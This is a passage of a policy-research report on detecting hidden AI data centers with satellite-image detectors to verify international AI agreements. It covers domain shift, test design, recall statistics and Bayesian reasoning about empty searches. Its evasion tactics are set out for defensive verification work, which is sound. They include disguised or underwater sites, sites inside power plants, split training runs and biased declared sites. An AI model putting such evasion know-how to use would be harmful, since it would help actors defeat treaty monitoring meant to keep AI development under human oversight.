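Satellites photograph every country, so a monitor has plenty of unlabelled images. The two main ways to use them are alignment and self-training.

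Alignment is meant to make the model represent images from the two countries similarly. In a common version, the developer trains a second model to predict the country from the detector's internal features, while training the detector to produce features that make those predictions wrong. If this succeeds, the features contain little information about the country, and a rule learned in one country is more likely to work in the other.

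Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) note in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that this approach may mostly align the background, because an object usually fills only a small part of an image. Deshmukh and colleagues add that too much alignment can erase the differences a detector needs to recognise an object.

Alignment can also cause false alarms when data centers are much rarer in the new country than in the training data. If alignment works perfectly, the features have the same distribution in both countries, so a detector that uses only those features must flag the same share of buildings in both. For example, if half the training buildings are data centers and the detector flags half of them, it will also flag about 50,000 of 100,000 local buildings, even if only 20 are data centers. The developer could adjust the training proportions to match the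 country, but that requires knowing how many data centers it has, which is what the monitor is trying to find out.

Self-training works in a loop:

1. The developer runs the detector on unlabelled local images.
2. The developer treats the most confident answers as correct labels.
3. The detector trains on those labels, and the process repeats.

Self-training can work well when most of the detector's confident answers are right. But if the detector confidently labels a hidden data center a warehouse, the building becomes a training example of a warehouse. Deshmukh and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and note that researchers have few theoretical guarantees about when self-training will converge on the right labels. More local images would not correct the mistake, and could reinforce it if several hidden sites share a design.

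Other methods need no local images. They alter the training images so that the model learns to ignore differences in style. One method uses a Fourier transform to separate the structure of an image from its overall appearance, then mixes in the appearance of other images. This could prepare a detector for a new sensor or season, but it does not change the buildings, so it would not show the model a data center without visible chillers.

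Research on methods that work without images from the new domain is also less advanced. Only three of the 63 methods that Deshmukh and colleagues tabulate are of this kind. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* compared recent methods on images from different parts of the world and found that they performed similarly but poorly.

### A few local labels

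Labelled local images have produced some of the clearest gains. Ranalli and colleagues started with models trained on data from outside New York, then replaced part of that data with New York images. When 20% of the training images were local, or about 160 of 800, the models reached around 90% of the score of a model trained only on local images. Further local images helped less. The team tested this only with New York as the target, so the share of local images needed could differ elsewhere.

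Retraining also helped when Du and colleagues moved a model to a new satellite and when the US military took Maven to Ukraine. In all these cases, the developers could find local examples of the object. But a monitor would struggle to find images of 160 different data centers in one country, because Epoch AI's whole catalogue has only 99 sites.

Harmless local buildings are much easier to find than local data centers. Adding them to the training data can reduce false alarms, as it did for brick kilns, but it doesn't show the detector what a local data center looks like. Some of the labels may also be wrong. If 20 of 100,000 buildings were hidden data centers, and a monitor picked 10,000 of the buildings at random and labelled them all as harmless, two of those labels would be wrong on average.

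Two wrong labels among 10,000 would probably do little damage. A greater danger is that analysts reject a flagged building because it looks like a cold store, then add it to the training data as a negative example. If it was a hidden data center, the detector learns to ignore the design its owner used to disguise it. The monitor should therefore add rejected buildings only after someone has confirmed their use by other means, such as a site visit.

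### Synthetic images

Developers can also create the missing examples. They can render a scene from a 3D model, generate one from a written description, insert an object into a real photograph, or change the style of an existing image. For example, a developer could show the same 40-megawatt hall under snow, on desert soil, or with its substation indoors.

Detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies narrowed this gap more by making the synthetic images more varied than by making them more realistic. Adding even a few real images to the training data can also help substantially. This may be because a model trained only on synthetic images learns to recognise artefacts of the software that produced them, and real images correct this.

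Synthetic images help a monitor most with plausible designs that it knows about but has rarely photographed. They can't cover a design that nobody has imagined, and a generator trained on known data centers may keep producing familiar designs. Hofmeijer and colleagues make the more general point that broader training data is not guaranteed to include the conditions in which a model will be used.

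Developers can also use synthetic images to test which features a detector depends on. They could remove one feature at a time from an image of a data center and see when the detector's score falls below the threshold. This would not measure recall on hidden sites, because the result depends on how closely the edited images resemble real buildings.

### Large pretrained satellite models

Developers can also start from a model pretrained on satellite images, often called a geospatial foundation model, such as the encoders in the calibration tests. Some of these models learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, others by matching images with captions. A developer who starts from one needs fewer labelled examples, and the pretraining data may already include images of the target country.

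Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained models on five environmental tasks with data from around the world. Pretraining tended to make models more robust when labelled data were limited, but it did not help them generalise to new regions. A model pretrained on many images of a country may still not have learned which buildings there are data centers.

*EarthShift*, by Doerksen and Kerner, is the broadest test of changing conditions. It covers eight pretrained satellite models, 11 tasks and five types of shift, including changes of region, time and sensor. For each task, they compared scores on familiar data with scores on a matching set of unfamiliar data. The models did about 20% worse on the unfamiliar data, regardless of their size, design or training method.

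Satellite models were only about as robust as general image models and models trained for a single task without this kind of pretraining. When the developers retrained the whole model for each task, none of the top three models came first in more than two types of shift.

A second set of tests damaged the images and left the places unchanged. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, applied 12 kinds of damage, including haze, blur, noise and rotation, at five levels of severity. These are the average losses for two of their six tasks:

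| Task | Type of pretraining | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of scene | Filling in hidden parts of images | 12 to 29 |
| Naming the type of scene | Matching images with text | 5 to 8 |
| Drawing boxes around objects | Either type | 5 to 8 (mAP) |

Motion blur hurt performance most overall, cutting one model's accuracy at naming scenes from 91% to 32%. But a change of scale hurt seven of the eight object detectors most, which matters if a monitor switches to a satellite with a different resolution. Larger models handled degraded images better when naming scenes but worse when detecting objects, so the largest model isn't always the best choice.

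Neither set of tests shows how many data centers a model would miss. *RSPDBench* (2026) points out that the damage in REOBench does not match the specifications of real sensors. It also notes that broad tests such as EarthShift usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure.

A monitor would also struggle to choose among these models. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that published results don't show which one is best for a given task. Lehmann and colleagues found that the ranking changes with the conditions and with the amount of training data. Examining the models' internal features doesn't settle the choice either. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (Mocharla and Patel, 2026) found at most a weak link between several measures of those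 features and a model's robustness on EarthShift, though it compared few models.

### Declared sites as training data

Declared data centers are the obvious source of local examples. An agreement could require countries to give the exact location, capacity and construction dates of each one. The monitor could then collect archived images of every site in different seasons and at each stage of construction. It could also use ordinary data centers that belong to banks or telephone companies, which have little reason to hide them.

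These examples would train the detector to recognize local roofs, substations and cooling equipment. They would be much less useful for finding a site whose owner has avoided the usual design. Companies build declared sites to be efficient, but a government may accept a cramped or expensive building if it attracts less attention.

The school study had a similar problem, although nobody was trying to hide the schools. In Honduras, the mappers checked 17,721 listed locations but could clearly recognise a school from above at only 4,265 of them. They set aside 12,400 as unrecognisable, and the models learned only from the recognisable schools. Maduako and colleagues warn that their models may therefore miss small schools, schools in crowded cities and schools in unusual buildings.

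Declared data centers could be an even more biased sample, because the government being monitored chooses which sites to declare. If the government knows that the monitor will train on those sites, it could put open-air chillers at every one and use a different design for the hidden sites. The detector might then find every declared site but rely more on chillers, which the hidden sites would lack.

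A hidden site that inspectors later confirm would be especially valuable because archived images would show how it looked before anyone suspected it. But one site shows only one design, which its owner may change after the discovery.

### Designing a sound test

A random split would leave the same countries and builders in both the training and test sets, so a sound test removes whole groups instead. An independent tester could run it as follows:

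1. Choose a country and remove all its labelled sites from the training data. If the monitor plans to adapt the detector with unlabelled local images, let the developers use those and nothing more.
2. Have the developers train the detector and fix its threshold before they see any test results.
3. Search a large area of the country, including thousands of ordinary buildings, and have analysts review the flags as they would in real use.
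4. Count how many of the known data centers the detector flagged and how many of those the analysts kept.
5. Repeat the process for other countries, then for sensors, seasons and designs that the developers have not trained on.

Companies reuse designs, so a detector trained on a company's sites in Texas may find its halls of the same type in Spain without being good at recognising Spanish data centers in general. The tester therefore also needs to remove every site of a given design, such as those with indoor substations, from the training data in all countries.

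Some test sites should be unknown to the developers. Companies could disclose unpublicised data centers to the tester in confidence, and a cooperative government could disguise an existing one. These sites would be more like the ones a monitor has to find than the well-known campuses in public catalogues are. The tester would need to keep adding new sites, because developers who learn which sites their detector missed can adjust it to find those sites.

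The report should give recall separately for each country, sensor, season and design, with the number of sites behind each figure. Photographing the same sites with two satellites in summer and winter is an easy way to compare sensors and seasons, but the four images of each building are evidence about only that building.

### How many test sites are enough

Suppose a detector finds all 10 data centers in a country held out from training. Its measured recall is 100%, but a detector with a much lower true recall could get the same result by luck. If r is the true recall and the sites are independent, the chance of finding all n of them is rⁿ. The lowest recall that is still plausible at 95% confidence, using a one-sided limit, is the value for which this chance is 5%:

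r = 0.05^(1/n).

For 10 sites, r is about 0.74. A detector that misses a quarter of all data centers therefore has a little more than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The limit rises slowly with the number of sites:

| Test sites, all found | True recall could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If the detector misses one of 10 sites, the limit falls to about 61%. To show a recall of at least 90% despite one miss, the tester would need 46 sites, compared with 29 if there were no misses.

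Few countries have that many large data centers, and dividing them into groups leaves even fewer for each test. Showing a recall of 90% for each of three designs in each of five countries would take at least 435 sites, more than four times as many as Epoch AI's catalogue contains. A tester could instead combine results across countries. If the detector found all 10 sites in each of the five countries, the lower limit on recall for all 50 together would be 94%. That limit applies only to the average over this particular mix of sites, and the limit for any one country would still be 74%.

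Similar sites also provide less evidence than the formula assumes. If one company built ten halls from the same plans, a model may detect all of them or miss all of them, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single hall.

A monitor that wants to use the detector in a sixth country faces the same difficulty, but with a sample of five countries instead of 50 sites. If the detector worked well in all five, the formula gives a lower limit of 55% for the share of countries where it works well, so it might still fail in nearly half of them. The formula also assumes that the tester picked the five at random, but they would probably be countries that publish a lot about their data centers, and the sixth might not.

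## What a failure to detect a site tells a monitor

Suppose a monitor searches a country for undeclared data centers, and analysts reject everything the model flags. The monitor could report that the search found nothing, that the country has no undeclared data center, or that its government is complying with the agreement. Each of these claims needs more support than the one before it.

### From an empty list to compliance

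A monitor that finds no site can conclude that none exists only by assuming that the search would have found one. That means assuming that usable images covered the place, that the model would have scored a data center there above the threshold, and that the analysts would not have mistaken it for a cold-storage warehouse.

Even if a state has no hidden data center, it may not be complying, because a violation might not require one. A government could carry out forbidden training at a declared data center or rent computing power abroad. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it. A government could also divide the work among many small clusters. MIRI proposed monitoring clusters above 16 H100s, but its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*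 (2026) warns that the proposal did not sufficiently address this threat.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the search for hidden data centers from checks on how declared ones are used. A violator needs to evade only one of these, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weaker one works. If a monitor had a 95% chance of finding a hidden site but only a 40% chance of noticing forbidden training at a declared one, a sensible violator would use the declared site.

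*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the IAEA's basic safeguards agreements concentrated on nuclear facilities that governments had declared, and that inspectors repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Where the agency has only a basic agreement, it can't verify that a country has no undeclared facilities. Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for inspectors to investigate suspect sites. Baker found no known major failures under this stronger system. That is encouraging, but a facility that nobody discovered would not appear in the record.

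### How much an empty list should change the estimate

Let p be the chance, before the search, that the country has a hidden site, and r the chance that the search would find it. Here r is the recall of the whole system, including the analysts. Assume that analysts correctly reject every false alarm, so a country without a hidden site always produces an empty list. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hidden site after an empty list is

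p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

If 20 of 100 countries have a hidden site, a monitor with 90% recall finds 18 of the sites and misses 2. It gets empty lists for 82 countries, and each of those countries still has about a 2.4% chance of having a hidden site. If domain shift has cut recall to 40%, the monitor misses 12 sites and gets 92 empty lists, so the chance rises to about 13%. A monitor who assumes 90% recall when the true figure is 40% therefore underestimates the chance of a hidden site by a factor of more than five.

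The starting estimate matters just as much:

| Chance of a hidden site before the search | After an empty list, recall 90% | After an empty list, recall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 13% |
| 50% | 9% | 38% |

A monitor would have to estimate the figure in the first column from other evidence, such as the government's motives or the number of AI chips it can't account for, because the detector can't supply it. Two governments that start from different estimates can look at the same empty list and reasonably disagree about whether a third government is cheating.

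The monitor will rarely know the detector's recall. If it considers 90% and 40% equally likely, it should average the two miss rates, which gives 35% and leaves about an 8% chance that a site exists. A recall of 90% in the country where the developers tested the detector doesn't justify using the 2.4% figure.

These differences could change a monitor's conclusion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives 90% confidence as an example of what a monitor might consider sufficient. A remaining chance of 2.4% would meet that standard, but 13% would not.

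Where to set the standard is a political decision. War on the Rocks draws this lesson from the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow. Each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government was willing to accept and did not come from a seismologist. The two countries failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

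### Adding a second method

A monitor left with a 13% chance of a hidden site might try a second method, also with a recall of 40%. How much this helps depends on whether the second method finds sites that the first one missed:

| Overlap between the misses | Hidden sites that both methods miss | Remaining chance of a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same sites | 60% | 13% |
| Partial overlap (correlation of 0.5) | 48% | 11% |
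| Independent misses | 36% | 8% |
| As little overlap as possible | 20% | 5% |

If two methods each miss 60% of sites and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If they miss exactly the same sites, the second method adds nothing. The best combination is two methods that find no sites in common, which together would find 80%.

A method with higher recall can therefore be the worse choice. Suppose the monitor could instead add a better image model that finds 60% of hidden sites, including all those the first model finds. The remaining chance of a hidden site would be about 9%, slightly higher than with an independent method that finds only 40%.

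Searching again with the same model may help if the first search missed a site because of cloud or a badly placed tile, but not if the model scores that kind of building as a warehouse in every image. In that case, a monitor that counted the two searches as independent would report 8% when the true figure was still 13%.

To measure how much the two methods' misses overlap, a tester can run both on the same test sites and count those that both miss. The methods could both miss a larger share of hidden sites than of test sites, because a government that knows about both methods will look for a site that neither can detect.

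### Methods that fail together

Two image models trained on the same catalogue are likely to miss the same sites, even if their designs differ. Analysts who learned from that catalogue may share the blind spot. Before the 1991 Gulf War, extra photo interpreters looking for fences and power lines would probably not have made Tarmiya look more suspicious.

Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images and can show a building from the side, but they still show only its exterior. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that aerial photographs have much the same problem with small sites as satellite images do. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

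Heat and power monitoring are closely related, since nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. A small site produces a weak signal for both. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could defeat energy monitoring by putting a data center inside a power plant. This would probably defeat heat monitoring too, and perhaps the image model, because many power plants already have cooling towers, a substation and a lot of waste heat.

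Heat detection and utility records don't always miss the same sites. A site that releases its heat into the sea still needs electricity, which may appear in a utility's records. A site with its own generators may not appear in those records, but the generators give off additional heat.

If inspectors visit only the buildings that the image model flagged, they can rule out false alarms, but they will never visit a site that the model missed, so even thorough inspections won't improve recall. To find more sites, inspectors need leads from other sources, such as an informant or a gap in a company's chip records.

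The methods for finding a data center on the seabed overlap much less. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, optical and radar satellites can't detect a working site 30 metres down, so they help mainly during construction and repairs. Underwater microphones could detect the site once it is running. Cloud also blocks optical and thermal sensors but not radar.

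*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "largely independent" layers of verification. They are security features in the chips, devices that record data traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

That description seems fair for a comparison of chip features with whistleblowers, for example, but it is less convincing within each group. A government that limits a project to a few loyal, closely watched people makes whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of spies less effective at once. More than 280 people outside Microsoft contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4, and over 1,200 to Google's Gemini, which would be a lot of people to keep quiet. Projects could need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

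For hidden sites, the technical layers depend on tracing chips from the factory onwards or on locking chips and servers so that they cannot run forbidden work. These methods also share a weakness, because chips sold before the methods were introduced would have neither a complete record nor a lock.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Researchers disagree about how much of a monitor's effort should go into searching for sites. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would concentrate on the chips. They doubt that satellites can find small sites or tell AI data centers from others, and they point out that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote, over 80% of data center electricity went to non-AI work. Inspectors who visited every large data center would therefore spend much of their time at ordinary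 ones, some of which run classified government networks.

Chip production also depends on a few companies that a monitor could watch. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

In the simplest version of chip tracking, owners register their chips and inspectors check a random sample in person. Cameras watch for chips leaving the building, and the monitor follows new chips from the factory to a registered data center. Later chips could report their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since a slow answer suggests a distant chip. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, but if its owner extracted the key, another chip could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart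 estimate that chips secure enough to prevent this are at least two years away.

Wasil and colleagues give satellites a larger role. They include remote sensing among ten methods and compare the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. The comparison works only if the holes are in different places. They also list ways to evade each method, several of which appear here:

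| Method | What the monitor has to assume | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite search | Hidden sites resemble ones the detector can recognise | The owner builds underground or releases heat into a large body of water |
| Power monitoring | The records are honest and the site's demand stands out | The owner puts the site inside a power plant |
| Chip tracking | The register includes older chips | The owner smuggles chips, makes them at home or fakes their location |
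| Inspections | Inspectors know where to go and can get in | The owner conceals hardware or falsifies logs |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Someone with knowledge will reveal it | The project is small and its staff are loyal |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* leaves satellite images out of its six layers because they can't fully settle any question a monitor has to answer, but it includes them as a supplement. Satellites can also make other methods more effective. For example, a government that builds underwater to avoid them may have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, and someone there might reveal the project.

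The disagreement is partly about size. Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for buildings might work if the monitor cared only about sites with more than about 50,000 chips, and they recommend watching data center construction as well as chips. But they doubt that large sites will be the main concern, because a government could split a training run across small ones.

The other main question is how many chips are already missing. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, since a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 each.

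Recent smuggling cases show how chips can disappear from the records. According to Epoch AI, US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent the servers on to China. At $30,000 per H100, that would buy about 83,000 chips, or fewer if the sum includes the rest of the servers. Epoch AI also cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that may have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia.

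Scher and Thiergart have the better argument about new chips, because disguising a building doesn't change a chip factory's production records. For older chips, and for countries that control their own factories, a monitor still needs to search for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar distinction, arguing that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the monitor has to search only for capacity that already existed when the agreement began.

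The two methods can also support each other. If chip records showed that a country had at most 20,000 chips unaccounted for, it could not have a hidden site with 100,000, however well disguised. The monitor could then concentrate on smaller sites, but image models are most likely to miss those.

### How to report a negative search

Research on hidden nuclear reactors offers a good model for reporting a search that found nothing. Running reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, so a distant detector could in principle reveal a secret reactor. *Theoretical Antineutrino Detection, Direction and Ranging at Long Distances* (2013) considers what such a search could establish if there were no reactor to find. The search could set an upper limit on a reactor's size, but it could never rule out reactors entirely, because a very small one would add too few particles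 to stand out from chance variation. In the paper's example, there is 90% confidence that no reactor in the search area averaged more than 190 megawatts of heat over the past year, and the limit near the centre is 90 megawatts.

That statement gives a place, a period, a size and a level of confidence. A report on data centers needs more, because a government can't disguise a reactor's antineutrinos but can disguise a building. The monitor should record:

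- the area searched, and the share of it for which there were usable images
- the sensors, their resolution, and the dates and seasons of the images
- the sizes and designs of data center on which testers had tried the detector
- its recall on comparable sites, with the number of sites and the lower limit
- the threshold, the number of flags, and the analysts' reasons for rejecting them
- any other methods used, and whether they would miss the same sites
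- places that the monitor could not examine, and why

A report might then read: "Images from May to September, at a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer, covered 90% of the country. We found no undeclared data center above 10 megawatts with visible cooling equipment. The same system found all 29 comparable test sites, which suggests a recall of at least 90% for sites of this kind. We have no evidence about its recall for underground sites, smaller sites or sites without visible cooling."

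These details allow a reader to calculate how reassuring the search is. Suppose a hidden site is equally likely to be anywhere in the country, and has a 50% chance of being a kind on which testers had tried the detector. Assume the detector finds 90% of those and none of the others. The chance that the search would find the site is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 40.5%.

Although the detector has a recall of 90%, the search as a whole has a recall of only about 40%, so finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden site only from 20% to about 13%. If the country does have a hidden site that the search missed, there is about a three-in-four chance that it is in the searched area but of a kind the detector can't recognise. Photographing the last tenth of the country would therefore help much less than adding a method that can find those kinds of site.

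Places the monitor could not examine need separate treatment, because a refusal of access can be evidence of a hidden site. Suppose a government with a hidden site would refuse access 60% of the time and an innocent one 20% of the time. A refusal would then raise a 20% chance of a hidden site to 43%. These rates are invented, and innocent governments also have military and commercial secrets to protect. Still, a monitor that recorded the refusal only as "nothing found" would omit the most informative result of its search.

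The report should also carry a date, because a government could start building the day after the last image. If the government has a 5% chance of opening a new hidden site each year, a 2.4% chance that a hidden site exists grows to about 7% after a year without another search.
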